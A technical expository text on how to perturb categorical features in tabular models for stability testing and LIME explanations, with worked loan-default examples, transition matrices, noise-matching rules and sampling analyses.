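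Neural networks often represent each level by a learned vector, called an embedding. Adding noise usually moves the vector to a point that matches no level. Rounding to the nearest level restores validity, but whether the level changes then depends on how close the other levels are. In *Discrete Diffusion Models*, a review of generative models that learn to undo the gradual corruption of their training data, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) report that adding Gaussian noise to embedded text and rounding back often causes rounding errors and poor samples. For explanations, Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) point out in *FIMAP* that a direction in embedding space means nothing to a user until someone translates it back into categories. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) perturbs a learned summary of the whole record and uses a decoder to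 turn the result back into features. The perturbation budget is then a distance in the learned space, so the analyst can't tell from it how many fields will change.

The remedy for all these problems is to change a category as one unit and always end on a valid level. Changing it as one unit matters even without Gaussian noise. If software redraws each of the three housing columns independently, using that column's own values, all three will be 0 in 25% of copies and more than one will be 1 in another 24%, so nearly half the copies won't match any housing category. The code in Capital One's *Module ablation.distributions* avoids this if the user supplies a map showing which columns belong together. With the map, it redraws the whole feature at once, and its Gaussian noise function stops with an error. Without the map, it treats every column as a separate number.

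### Whether to change categories at all

Levene and Harris never change categories because they consider someone with a different gender to be a different data item. Prakash and colleagues partly agree, arguing that categories often divide a population into coarse segments, so a change of category is rarely small, and that it may also make the rest of the record implausible. For instance, changing the season from winter to summer should come with a large change in temperature. They still allow such changes where a test needs them, for example when most of a model's predictors are categorical, and they design their method for categories that are unrelated to the numeric features.

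The objection is a good reason not to call a change of category small noise, but it doesn't justify leaving categorical features out of the test. A test that holds them fixed gives no information about how the model uses them. In Prakash and colleagues' own results, boosted trees were the most volatile of the three models under small numeric noise, but the most stable at every budget when only categorical features changed. An analyst who had run only the numeric test might have rejected the model that Prakash and colleagues preferred.

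Sometimes the analyst wants to study the effect of a large change, even if the altered record describes a different person. For example, a lender may need to know whether a decision would change if the recorded sex were different and the rest of the application stayed the same.

### Replacement rules as transition matrices

A rule for replacing levels can be written as a transition matrix. Each row is a current level, each column is a new level, and each entry is the probability of changing from one to the other, so each row adds up to 1. Gouweleeuw, Kooiman and colleagues (1998) used such matrices in *Post Randomisation for Statistical Disclosure Control* to protect the privacy of people in published survey data by randomly changing some of their answers with known probabilities.

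Analysts usually replace categorical values using one of four rules. In the first three, β is the probability that the analyst selects a value for replacement.

- **Uniform replacement** draws the new level from all K levels with equal probability. The chance of moving to any particular other level is β/K.
- **Redrawing from the training shares** draws level k with probability m_k, its share of the training data. The chance of moving to k is βm_k.
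- **Masking** replaces the level with a special value that means "unknown".
- **Distance-weighted replacement** makes near levels more likely than far ones. In the version that Yuan and colleagues describe, the probability of going from level j to level k is proportional to exp(−d_jk²/σ²), where d_jk is the distance between the levels and σ controls how far values tend to move.

The table applies them to housing with β = 0.3. For the distance-weighted rule, σ is 0.6 and the distances are the gaps in h (0.7 between own and rent, 0.8 between rent and other, 1.5 between own and other). Each cell lists figures for own, rent and other, in that order, with some rounding.

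| Rule | From own | From rent | From other | Overall shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 52%, 34.5%, 13.5% |
| Training shares | 0.88, 0.105, 0.015 | 0.18, 0.805, 0.015 | 0.18, 0.105, 0.715 | 60%, 35%, 5% |
| Mask | 0.70, 0, 0 | 0, 0.70, 0 | 0, 0, 0.70 | 42%, 24.5%, 3.5%, and 30% unknown |
| Distance-weighted | 0.795, 0.204, 0.002 | 0.180, 0.702, 0.119 | 0.002, 0.144, 0.854 | 54%, 37.5%, 8.5% |

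Uniform replacement treats all levels as equally good substitutes, which makes rare levels more common. "Other" grows from 5% of applicants to 13.5%, and 70% of the copies with that level originally had a different one. If the model learned little about "Other" because it saw few examples, much of the measured instability will come from that level. Because the draw can return the original level, a feature with two levels changes in only half of the selected copies. Capital One's code includes a version that draws only from the other levels, so the value always changes.

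Redrawing from the training shares assumes that the current level carries no information about the new one. It is the only rule in the table that keeps the overall shares. *GraDE* (2026) describes a generative model for graphs that corrupts its data by redrawing node and edge types from their shares of the training set. Few people move into a rare level, but the people already in it move often. Housing, for example, changes in 12% of owners' copies and 28.5% of copies of people with other housing. A stability score for each person would therefore tend to make the rare group look less stable even if the model treated everyone alike. In the extreme case, β = 1, which Prakash and colleagues call "shuffling", the new level has the same distribution whatever the person started with.

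Masking is suitable only for a model that can handle unknown values, and the loan model can't. If the mask sets all three housing columns to 0, then h is 0, the value for owners. Masking would leave the applicant's probability at 0.354 and make the model treat every masked renter as an owner. Masking is the dominant choice in the large models for undoing corruption that Yuan and colleagues review, but those models are trained on masked inputs. A credit model needs similar training, for example on data with a separate "unknown" level.

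The distance-weighted rule depends on the distances being right. With these distances, it almost never changes owners to other housing, and nearly all the people it changes to other housing are renters. For the loan applicant, the refusal rate is 20% under both the uniform and distance-weighted rules, because changing her from owner to either renter or other housing reverses her decision. But changes to other housing, which has a higher default probability, account for half of those refusals under the uniform rule and fewer than 1% under the distance-weighted rule.

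### Keeping the overall shares

Preserving the category shares matters when the perturbed data should still represent the same population, for example when the analyst measures accuracy on a perturbed test set. If the share of "other" nearly triples, the loss of accuracy combines the effects of wrong housing codes and a different customer base.

Write π_j for the share of level j and P_jk for the probability of moving from j to k. The shares stay the same, on average, if for every level k

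π_1P_1k + π_2P_2k + … + π_KP_Kk = π_k

*On Invariant Post Randomization for Statistical Disclosure Control* (Nayak and Adeshiyan, 2014) describes two ways to meet this condition without simply redrawing from the shares. One changes level j with probability θπ_min/π_j, where π_min is the share of the rarest level and θ lies between 0 and 1, and picks the new level uniformly from the others. With θ = 0.3, housing changes for 2.5% of owners, 4.3% of renters and 30% of people with other housing. Every pair of levels then exchanges equal numbers of people, 0.75% of all applicants in each direction, so the shares stay the same. The drawback is that the rarest level limits how many people can change, to only 15% of applicants even at θ = 1.

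The other construction starts from any matrix the analyst chooses and adds a second random step. This step replaces each value produced by the first with a level drawn from the original levels of everyone who ended up with that value. Under the uniform rule above, 44% of the people recorded as "other" after the first step were originally owners, 26% were renters and 30% had other housing, so the second step reassigns them in those proportions. Owners then end up in other housing in 3.9% of copies instead of 10%, and the shares return to 60% owners, 35% renters and 5% other housing.

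Applying either method to each feature separately preserves the share of each level but weakens the links between features. Treating every combination of levels as one level of a single large feature solves this, and combinations that never occur in the data stay absent. The matrix becomes unwieldy with many features, so Nayak and Adeshiyan suggest holding some features fixed and perturbing the rest within groups of records that share the fixed values, such as changing postcodes only within a county. They prove that this also preserves the share of each combination. It is a simple form of conditional sampling. The *pram* function in the R package sdcMicro, documented on its *Post Randomization* page, applies either a share-preserving matrix or one that the user supplies.

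### Methods that need gradients

A random draw is not differentiable, which is a problem for methods that search for a perturbation by following the gradient of the model's output. Of the attacks that *TabAttackBench* compares, only PGD made much use of one-hot columns. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each one.

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. Let π_k now be the probability of drawing level k. For each level, the software draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes g_k = −log(−log U). Picking the level with the largest value of log π_k + g_k gives an exact draw from the probabilities π. The relaxation replaces this pick with a weighted mixture:

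y_k = exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the mixture is to a single level. Suppose the housing probabilities are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the random terms are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5. "Rent", the second level, then has the largest total. The mixture is (0.43, 0.55, 0.02) at τ = 1 and (0.07, 0.93, 0.00) at τ = 0.1. A low temperature gives nearly valid vectors but makes the gradients erratic, so users must compromise between the two.

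Chapman-Rounds and colleagues use this in FIMAP, which trains a neural network to produce the smallest perturbation that changes a model's decision. Since the model may have no usable gradient, they first train another network to approximate it. The perturbing network outputs a log probability for each level of each categorical feature. The training objective adds a fixed penalty η for each feature whose level changes, however different the two levels are.

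The mixtures break the valid-level rule, and the model's response to them can be misleading. For the τ = 1 mixture above, the loan model gives the applicant a default probability of 0.454, which would mean approval. But the draw this mixture approximates is "rent", and a renter would be refused at 0.525. Mixtures are therefore suitable for guiding the search, but the analyst should convert the result to a single level and run the real model on it before reporting anything. When there are few categories, as for the loan applicant, who has only two alternatives, it is easier to skip gradients and try every level.

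### The pseudo-distance method

Prakash and colleagues wanted to make small changes to categorical features, so they needed to define which levels are close. Their pseudo-distance between two levels is the difference between the average outcomes of the records at those levels. In the Taiwanese credit data, the default rates are 0.197 for customers with a graduate education, 0.235 for university, 0.256 for high school and 0.077 for others. The largest difference is 0.180, between high school and others. Dividing every difference by this one puts the distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

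The budget b limits the total distance. If p categorical features are open to change, a new combination of levels is allowed when its distances from the original add up to at most b × p. With education alone, p is 1, and the rule gives:

| Current level | To graduate | To university | To high school | To others | Allowed at b = 0.2 | Allowed at b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.67 | none | university, high school |
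| University | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | high school | high school, graduate |
| High school | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 | university | university, graduate |
| Others | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | none | none |

At the lower budget, b = 0.2, the education value can change only for customers with university or high-school education, and it cannot change for the "others" group at either budget. A stability score at b = 0.2 therefore does not measure how the model responds to a wrong education code for half of the levels.

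The method then samples uniformly from the allowed combinations, so distance determines only whether a move is possible. With education alone and b = 0.4, a customer with a university education is equally likely to move to high school or graduate school, although high school is nearer.

A preference for near levels does appear when several features share a budget, because a small change to one feature leaves more room for changes to the others. Suppose that sex, education and marital status can all vary for a married customer with a university education, and that every combination occurs in the data. At b = 0.4 the total budget is 1.2, which permits 14 changed combinations. Five of them have high-school education, four keep university, three have graduate education and two have "others". Sharing the budget makes the change to "others" possible, although the same b ruled it out when education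 varied alone. Tests with the same b are therefore not equivalent if they have different numbers of categorical features.

The first of two further restrictions is that the new combination of categories must occur in the training data. This excludes contradictions between categories, such as a Sunday that is a working day, but the method perturbs numeric features independently, so it can still pair a summer label with a winter temperature. The restriction also becomes very strict as the number of categorical features grows. Ten features with five levels each have 9.8 million combinations, and a training set of 30,000 records can contain at most 0.3% of them, so the method would exclude many combinations that are possible but absent from the data. It would also allow an impossible combination if a single faulty record contained it.

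The other restriction is an acceptance probability, which Prakash and colleagues call *max_prop*. The two levels of a binary feature are always at distance 1, so perturbing a binary feature alone changes no copies at any budget below 1 and every copy at a budget of 1. Accepting each proposed change with probability 0.5 leaves half the copies unchanged. For binary features, the acceptance probability rather than the distance therefore determines how many copies change. It is a flip rate, which the analyst has to justify in some other way.

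Prakash and colleagues include sex, a binary feature, among the features to perturb and set the categorical budget to 0.2. With three features, this allows a total distance of 0.6, so under their rule no customer's sex can change, and neither can the marital status of single customers. The neural network's extra volatility at that budget in the published comparison must therefore come from changes among the three main education levels and between "married" and "others".

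Marital status shows a weakness in the scaling. The default rates are 23.5% for married customers, 21.2% for single ones and 23.6% for others. The largest gap, 2.4 percentage points, becomes a distance of 1, as does the 18-point gap in education. Prakash and colleagues scale the distances so that no feature dominates, but a distance of 0.5 then represents 9 points of default risk in education and 1.2 points in marital status. Their formula allows a weight for each feature, and multiplying the marital distances by 0.13 would put both features on the same scale of risk. If the groups are small, the gaps may also be mostly due to chance. For a level with 300 customers and a default rate of 24%, the standard error of that rate is about 2.5 points, as large as the largest gap for marital status.

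A more basic problem is that levels with the same average outcome can differ in every other way. "Married" and "others" are only 0.03 apart by this measure, although "others" may include divorced and separated people. Averages also mix the effect of a level with the effects of anything correlated with it. University customers may default more often than graduates because they earn less, and the distance would then partly measure income.

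Using outcomes also makes the test easier to pass. A small budget only allows replacements between levels with similar default rates, and a model that predicts well will give similar predictions for those levels, on average. A low score is therefore partly a result of the test's design. A high score is more informative because it shows that the model separates groups whose actual default rates are close. An interaction with another feature may justify this separation, but it is worth checking for overfitting. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge the measure's limits and recommend subject-matter expertise where it is available.

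### Other ways to measure distance between levels

The simplest alternative is to set the distance between any two different levels to 1, as Gower distance, a common measure for mixed data, does for categorical features. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) criticises Gower distance for giving categories too much influence, because a categorical difference always counts as the maximum while numeric differences are usually smaller. Using this distance to choose a new level treats all the other levels alike.

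Expert knowledge works best in fields that have already measured similarity. Biologists have tables, such as BLOSUM, of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution, and Yuan and colleagues suggest using them to calibrate the corruption of protein sequences. Few business categories have anything comparable. A lender could ask its underwriters which kinds of housing resemble each other. Three kinds make only three pairs to judge, but 50 occupations make 1,225, so it is more practical to group the occupations first.

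Co-occurrence measures infer similarity from the rest of the data, on the principle that two levels are close if the people in them are otherwise alike. One version, which *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) describes, takes half the sum of the absolute differences between two levels' distributions over another feature. Suppose the lender also records employment:

| Housing | Employed | Retired | Not working |
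|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Rent | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Other | 60% | 5% | 35% |

The distance between owning and renting is half of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10, which is 0.15. Renting and other housing are 0.20 apart, and owning and other housing 0.30. These distances don't use the outcome or the model, so they don't favour changes that the model will ignore. But they fall to zero when the two features are independent, which makes the levels look interchangeable even if they have very different effects on default. An analyst who uses them should check that the other features differ between the levels.

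Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods, offers a distance of this kind and another based on the model's average prediction for each level. According to its documentation, random replacement and rankings by frequency both miss the structure of a category. The underlying paper, *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019), uses the distances to search for a realistic change that would alter a prediction. In a worked example on census data, Seldon, the company behind Alibi, shows how the library converts the levels to numbers based on the distances and perturbs those numbers. Converting each level to a single number will distort some distances. The three housing distances above don't fit on a line, for instance, because 0.15 and 0.20 add up to 0.35 instead of 0.30. The model-based distance is reasonable for explaining a model but a poor choice for testing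 the same model's stability, because it defines levels as close when the model predicts about the same for them. This is a stronger form of the circularity in using average outcomes.

Embeddings also provide distances, which the weighted rule above can use directly. Yuan and colleagues report that early attempts to corrupt text this way were harder to tune and less stable than masking. That finding concerns training a generative model, so it doesn't rule out using embedding distances to test a classifier. But if the embedding comes from the classifier being tested, its distances reflect what that classifier has learned, so the test is again circular.

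To simulate data errors, the analyst can take the matrix from an audit and doesn't need a distance. If checks on 1,000 home owners show that clerks recorded 12 as renters and one as having other housing, the row for owners is 0.987, 0.012 and 0.001. Such a matrix will rarely preserve the overall share of each level, and it shouldn't be adjusted to do so, since real errors may well produce one level more often than others. It may also contain frequent moves between levels that no distance would treat as close, such as two neighbouring entries in a drop-down menu.

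## Setting comparable noise levels for numeric and categorical features

An analyst who perturbs debt (numeric) and housing (categorical) in the same test has to choose a noise level for each, and these levels largely determine which feature affects the result most. The analyst can set one level, such as the standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise on the numeric features, and calculate how often the categories should change to match, but only after deciding which property the two kinds of noise should share. For σ = 0.05, defensible choices of that property give category changes in anywhere from less than 0.1% to 4% of copies.

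### Matching the average size of the change

One explicit rule comes from Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a library for benchmarking explanation methods. It matches the mean absolute change. For Gaussian noise, this is

E|σε| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

A feature coded 0 or 1 changes by 1 when it flips and by 0 otherwise, so its mean absolute change is the flip rate r. Setting r equal to the mean absolute change under Gaussian noise gives r = σ√(2/π), or 4.0% at σ = 0.05.

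Agarwal and colleagues say they use this formula "in all cases", but the default settings they list are σ = 0.05 and a flip rate of 0.03, which the formula would give for σ = 0.038. Anyone using the library should set the flip rate explicitly and report it.

The flip rate can instead be set by matching the mean squared change, which is σ² for Gaussian noise and still r for the 0/1 feature, because 1 squared is 1. At σ = 0.05 this gives a flip rate of 0.25%, sixteen times lower than under the absolute rule. The rate is lower because flipping makes a few large changes, and squaring gives these more weight than the small changes Gaussian noise makes to nearly every copy. The absolute rule's rate is 0.80/σ times the squared rule's, so the ratio grows as the noise gets smaller. Matching the median change is impossible, because it is zero for any feature that flips in fewer than half the copies.

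A sensible default is to match noise levels using the same kind of average as the final score. Agarwal and colleagues measure the mean absolute change in the prediction when they test explanations. Under their rule, a numeric and a 0/1 feature with equal weights in a linear model produce equal scores when perturbed one at a time. Prakash and colleagues use a root-mean-square stability score. With that score and σ = 0.05, the rule from Agarwal and colleagues would make the 0/1 feature look four times as influential as a numeric feature with the same weight.

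The choice between squared and absolute matching can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a rival to the lender's model halves the weight on debt to 0.4 and makes both housing effects 20% larger. The analyst adds noise with b = 0.1 to debt and redraws housing from its overall shares often enough that it changes at the rate set by the matching rule. With squared matching, housing changes in 1% of copies, and the root mean square change in the score s over all applicants is 0.116 for the lender's model and 0.108 for the rival. With absolute matching, housing changes in 8% of copies and the root mean square changes are 0.250 and 0.287, so the rival now looks less stable.

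Both rules also depend on the units of the numeric feature. Agarwal and colleagues rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so their σ is a fraction of the feature's range. In a column whose range spans six standard deviations, σ = 0.1 is 0.6 of a standard deviation. In a very skewed column whose range spans fifty, it is five standard deviations, which would be much larger than the differences between most values, yet the flip rate is 8% in both cases.

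At very low noise, the rule almost never changes categories. For their stability tests, Agarwal and colleagues set σ to 0.00001, which gives a flip rate of about 1 in 125,000. They draw 1,000 copies of each record, so a given 0/1 feature would flip at least once for fewer than 1% of records. The resulting scores almost exclusively measure stability under numeric noise.

### How one-hot encoding changes the distance

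When an applicant moves from owning to renting, one housing column drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. The total absolute change and the total squared change are both 2. If the analyst matches either total to the noise on a single numeric feature, the rates above halve, to 2.0% for absolute change and 0.125% for squared change at σ = 0.05. The rates also halve for a two-level feature if the software stores it as two columns instead of one, although the information is identical.

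The number of levels K doesn't affect this distance, but it matters if the analyst compares the category with K noisy columns. Gaussian noise on all K columns has a total mean absolute change of 0.80Kσ, so the matching rate is 0.40Kσ. At σ = 0.05, that is 6% for three levels and 20% for ten, and above 50 levels the formula gives a probability greater than 1.

Applying the flip rate to each column separately would again produce invalid housing, in 11.2% of copies at a rate of 4.0%.

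Standardising the columns first introduces another distortion. Owning is then farther from other housing (5.0) than from renting (2.9), only because other housing is rare.

Adding noise to learned embeddings doesn't remove the dependence on K. *Continuous Diffusion for Mixed-Type Tabular Data* (2023) reports how well a generative model trained on a single categorical feature with equally likely levels could recover the original level from a noisy embedding. Features with few levels needed more noise to lose the same amount of signal, so a shared σ would disturb an occupation code with 50 levels more than a yes/no field.

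### A common scale that needs no distances

Another approach is to match the correlation between the original and perturbed values. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) defines such noise for categorical features. Each feature independently keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise receives a new value drawn from its own distribution. This is the rule of redrawing from the training shares, with β = 1 − ρ. The original and perturbed values have correlation ρ across the population whatever numbers an analyst assigns to the levels, so the analyst doesn't need to decide how far renting is from owning.

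For a numeric feature z that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the equivalent is

z̃ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) ε

where ε is a fresh standard normal draw. The perturbed value again has correlation ρ with the original. At ρ = 1 nothing changes, and at ρ = 0 both kinds of feature are completely redrawn.

Small numeric noise corresponds to very rare changes of category on this scale. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 means ρ = 0.995, so the analyst redraws housing in 0.5% of copies. About half of those draws return the original level, so housing changes in 0.26% of copies. The table compares this rule with the others. Each cell is the share of copies in which a category changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the numeric noise.

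| What the two kinds of noise have in common | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change, one 0/1 column | 4.0% | 8.0% | 40% |
| Mean absolute change, one-hot columns | 2.0% | 4.0% | 20% |
| Mean squared change, one 0/1 column | 0.25% | 1.0% | 25% |
| Mean squared change, one-hot columns | 0.125% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| Correlation ρ, for housing | 0.06% | 0.26% | 6.9% |

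The correlation scale also gives a formula for how a model responds. Any model f of independent features splits uniquely into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction component for each larger set of features. The main effect of housing is the average output for a given kind of housing minus the overall average. The interaction of two features is the average output given both, minus their main effects and the overall average. Larger sets follow the same pattern. We write f_S for the component of a set S with |S| features.

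Each component averages to zero when any one of its features is redrawn. In a perturbed copy, all the features in S keep their values with probability ρ^|S|, and then the component is unchanged. Otherwise at least one of them is new, and the component averages to zero. So its expected value over the copies is ρ^|S| f_S(x). The components are also uncorrelated with one another, so multiplying by the original output and averaging over all records gives what O'Donnell calls the noise stability:

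E[f(x) f(x̃)] = Σ_S ρ^|S| ‖f_S‖²

Here ‖f_S‖² is the mean square of the component, and the sum includes the constant, for which |S| = 0. Since x and x̃ have the same distribution, the mean squared change in the output follows directly:

E[(f(x̃) − f(x))²] = 2 Σ_S (1 − ρ^|S|) ‖f_S‖²

One of O'Donnell's examples has two features, each with three equally likely levels a, b and c, and an output of 1 only when both are c. A fraud alarm that requires two warning codes would work this way. The output has variance 8/81, with 2/81 from each main effect and 4/81 from the interaction. At ρ = 0.9 the noise stability is (1 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.81)/81 = 0.0968. Direct calculation gives the same result. Each c is still c with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933, so both are still c with probability 0.871, and 0.871 × 1/9 = 0.0968. The noise shrinks the main effects by 10% and the interaction by 19%, so models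 that rely on combinations of codes are less stable under it.

For Gaussian features, Hermite polynomials do the job of the components. They are a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the normal distribution, and *Dimension Reduction for Polynomials over Gaussian Space and Applications* (2017) sets out this expansion beside the one for finite categories. *On Lifting Integrality Gaps to SSEH Hardness for Globally Constrained CSPs* (2023) defines the matching noise operator. If c_α is the coefficient of a polynomial with total degree |α|, then

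E[f(x) f(x̃)] = Σ_α ρ^|α| c_α²

In the numeric formula, polynomial degree takes the place of the number of features. *Low coordinate degree algorithms I* (2024) explains that the decomposition into components holds for any independent features. The two formulas can therefore be combined for mixed data. With separate noise levels ρ_c for categories and ρ_n for numbers, a term that involves k categorical features and has degree d in the numeric ones is multiplied by ρ_c^k ρ_n^d.

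The loan score s has no interactions and is linear in debt. If debt is normally distributed and independent of housing, the score's mean squared change at a shared ρ is 2(1 − ρ)(0.64 + 0.18), where 0.64 and 0.18 are the variances that debt and housing contribute to the score. Debt therefore accounts for 78% of the instability at every noise level, the same as its share of the variance. Matching these shares is a reasonable meaning for "comparable", at least for a model this simple.

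When a model's response to a numeric feature has jumps or curves, using the same ρ for all features shrinks numeric effects more than categorical ones. Suppose one model adds a fixed amount to the score when debt is above average, and another adds the same amount for one of two equally common categories. At ρ = 0.9, debt crosses the average in 14% of perturbed copies, but the category changes in only 5%. The difference arises because a step function includes high-degree polynomials, which shrink by higher powers of ρ, while the effect of a single categorical feature shrinks by only one factor of ρ.

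The formulas assume independent features, which real tables rarely have. If renters tend to carry more debt, redrawing housing alone changes the joint distribution and can produce implausible records. The analyst can still run the test, but can't use the formulas to interpret the score. Correlation among numeric features is easier to handle. If those features are jointly normal, giving ε the same correlation matrix preserves their joint distribution. Skewed columns need to be transformed to a normal shape first.

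Correlated noise also pulls values towards the average, unlike the additive noise in most tools. With a noise term of 0.5, ρ is 0.866, so copies of an applicant whose debt is 3 standard deviations above average centre on 2.6. Additive noise would leave them centred on 3 but raise the standard deviation of debt across all applicants from 1 to 1.12. The pull towards the average is useful when the perturbed data should represent the same population. It is wrong for ordinary measurement error, since a credit bureau doesn't systematically under-report unusually large debts. The difference between the two methods is negligible when the noise is small.

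### Matching by effect, and setting budgets by hand

Another option is to choose the category rate that moves the model's output as much as the numeric noise does. At b = 0.1, noise in debt moves the loan score by 0.08 (root mean square), and redrawing housing in 1.8% of copies moves it by the same amount. But if the lender retrained the model and the housing effects doubled, the matching rate would fall to 0.44% and the housing result would still be 0.08, so the test would hide the doubling it was supposed to detect. Setting the rates on one reference model and reusing them for the others avoids this, though the reference model then influences every comparison.

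The pseudo-distance of Prakash and colleagues is a milder case of matching by effect, because at low budgets it rules out switching a feature between the levels whose average outcomes differ most.

Many analysts set both levels by hand. Automunge, a library that prepares tabular data, has a parameter for the share of categorical entries that receive noise, which can differ between training and test data. *Stochastic Perturbations of Tabular Features for Non-Deterministic Inference with Automunge* (2022) includes an example that sets it to 0.1. The user also chooses whether to draw replacements uniformly or according to the observed category frequencies, so a setting of 0.1 can disturb the data by quite different amounts.

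Prakash and colleagues use a numeric budget of 0.05 and a categorical budget of 0.2 in their main comparison. When they vary both together, they make the categorical budget five times the numeric one. They explain that categories need a high budget to change at all. That is a practical reason for a large categorical budget, but a ratio of four or five has no direct interpretation, because the numeric budget is a fraction of a standard deviation and the categorical budget limits a sum of scaled differences in default rates.

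Setting the levels by hand is the right approach when the perturbations imitate data errors and the analyst has measured the error rates. There is then no reason to make the two levels match.

### Reporting a grid of noise levels

No conversion between numeric and categorical noise levels suits every purpose, so the safest approach is to report the result for each combination of the two. The table does this for the loan applicant. Rows are the additive noise b in debt, columns are the probability β of redrawing housing from the overall shares, and each cell is the percentage of copies that the lender refuses.

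| Noise in debt | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 40.0 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 36.3 |
| b = 0.25 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| b = 0.5 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 29.9 |
| b = 1 | 22.7 | 24.1 | 27.0 | 37.2 |

Two cells have almost the same refusal rate for different reasons. At b = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the rate is 9.0%, and 71% of those refusals are copies that still own a home but have more debt. At b = 0.25 and β = 0.3 the rate is 8.9%, and 99% of the refusals involve a change of housing. A lender therefore needs this breakdown as well as the rate to know whether to check its debt figures, as in the first case, or its housing codes, as in the second.

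The grid also shows that the two effects are not additive. When housing changes often, a little noise in debt lowers the refusal rate, from 40.0% to 29.3% in the last column. A renter with the applicant's debt is only just over the limit, so noise in debt brings many of the renting copies back below it. Someone who raised both noise levels together in a fixed ratio could miss this drop or mistake it for robustness.

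The first row and first column are worth including because they isolate each kind of noise. Levene and Harris, who never change categories, report only the equivalent of the first column. Prakash and colleagues' three models ranked differently depending on whether numbers, categories or both changed, so an analyst with only the joint figure couldn't have explained why the neural network came last.

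A grid of five levels by four takes twenty runs, which takes little compute for most tabular models. Reusing the same random draws in every cell makes the differences between cells less noisy. The analyst can then mark the combination that best matches known errors. With the credit bureau's error of b = 0.115 and the audited error rates for owners' housing codes, the lender refuses the applicant in 1.1% of copies, essentially always because of the housing code.

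## Sampling neighbours for local surrogate explanations

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model, called a surrogate, around a single record. For tables it works in four steps:

1. Draw a few thousand neighbours, which are perturbed copies of the record.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each neighbour a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
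4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, and report its coefficients as the attribution.

The perturbation model is the rule for drawing neighbours in step 1. For categorical features, the weights in step 3 can't make up for a poor choice of neighbours.

### How the Python and R versions draw neighbours

According to its documentation, the Python package LIME draws numeric values from a normal distribution fitted to the training column, and categorical values in proportion to their training frequencies. It then recodes each category as 1 if the neighbour has the same level as the original record and 0 otherwise. LIME fits the surrogate to this indicator alone, so the surrogate cannot distinguish between the levels coded 0. If the original record is a homeowner's, for example, renters and people who neither rent nor own are both coded 0.

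By default the package also cuts every numeric column into four bins at its quartiles and treats the bins as categories. *lime tabular*, a copy of the source code, shows that the software picks a bin by its training frequency, records whether it matches the original's bin, and then draws a number inside the chosen bin. It draws 5,000 neighbours and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients.

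None of this places the neighbours near the record. With binning switched off, the draws centre on the training mean, so the loan applicant's neighbours would have an average debt of 0 instead of her 0.5. The option *sample_around_instance* moves the centre to her own value, but in the source code it takes effect only when binning is off.

The weights don't do much to restore locality either. With binning on, the squared distance D² is the number of features on which a neighbour differs from the original, and the weight is

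exp(−D² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.75√d

where d is the number of features and ν is the kernel width, also called the bandwidth. A neighbour that differs on every feature has D² = d, so its weight is exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41 however many features there are. The most distant neighbours therefore count two fifths as much as the closest ones.

The R version also draws categories by training frequency. Gruber's *LIME and Sampling* describes its three options for numerical features: quantile bins with uniform draws inside each bin (the default), a normal distribution, or a kernel density estimate (a smoothed version of the column's own distribution). By default, it weights each neighbour by 1 minus the Gower distance. Both versions draw each feature separately, so the neighbours don't preserve correlations between features.

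### The loan applicant with debt held fixed

Suppose LIME perturbs only the applicant's housing and leaves her debt at 0.5. The surrogate then has one input, the indicator for "owns", and its coefficient is her default probability minus the average over neighbours with different housing. If the software draws levels by training share, 87.5% of those neighbours rent and 12.5% have other housing:

0.354 − (0.875 × 0.525 + 0.125 × 0.711) = −0.194

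If it draws the levels uniformly, half of them rent and half have other housing:

0.354 − (0.5 × 0.525 + 0.5 × 0.711) = −0.264

The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, but the attribution is about a third larger in the second.

Closeness weights can't correct this, because renting and other housing are equally far from owning. With two features and the default kernel width, every neighbour who doesn't own has a weight w of 0.64. The weighted average over those neighbours is

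(0.875w × 0.525 + 0.125w × 0.711) / (0.875w + 0.125w)

and w cancels. The R version's Gower distance has the same problem. To turn the first answer into the second, the analyst would have to weight each neighbour in other housing seven times as heavily as each renter. That would correct for how often the sampler draws each level, and it has nothing to do with closeness.

The kernel width affects the coefficient only through the ridge penalty. At the default width of 1.06, the penalty shrinks the coefficient by about 0.1%. If the analyst cut the width to about 0.26, the neighbours who don't own would have so little total weight that the penalty would halve the coefficient. The mixture of renters and others among those neighbours would stay the same.

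It is better to give the surrogate a separate column for each alternative level. The applicant's probability is 0.171 lower than if she rented and 0.357 lower than if she had other housing, and neither figure depends on how often the sampler draws each level. If a feature has 50 levels, the analyst would need to group them first or report only the comparisons that matter to the reader.

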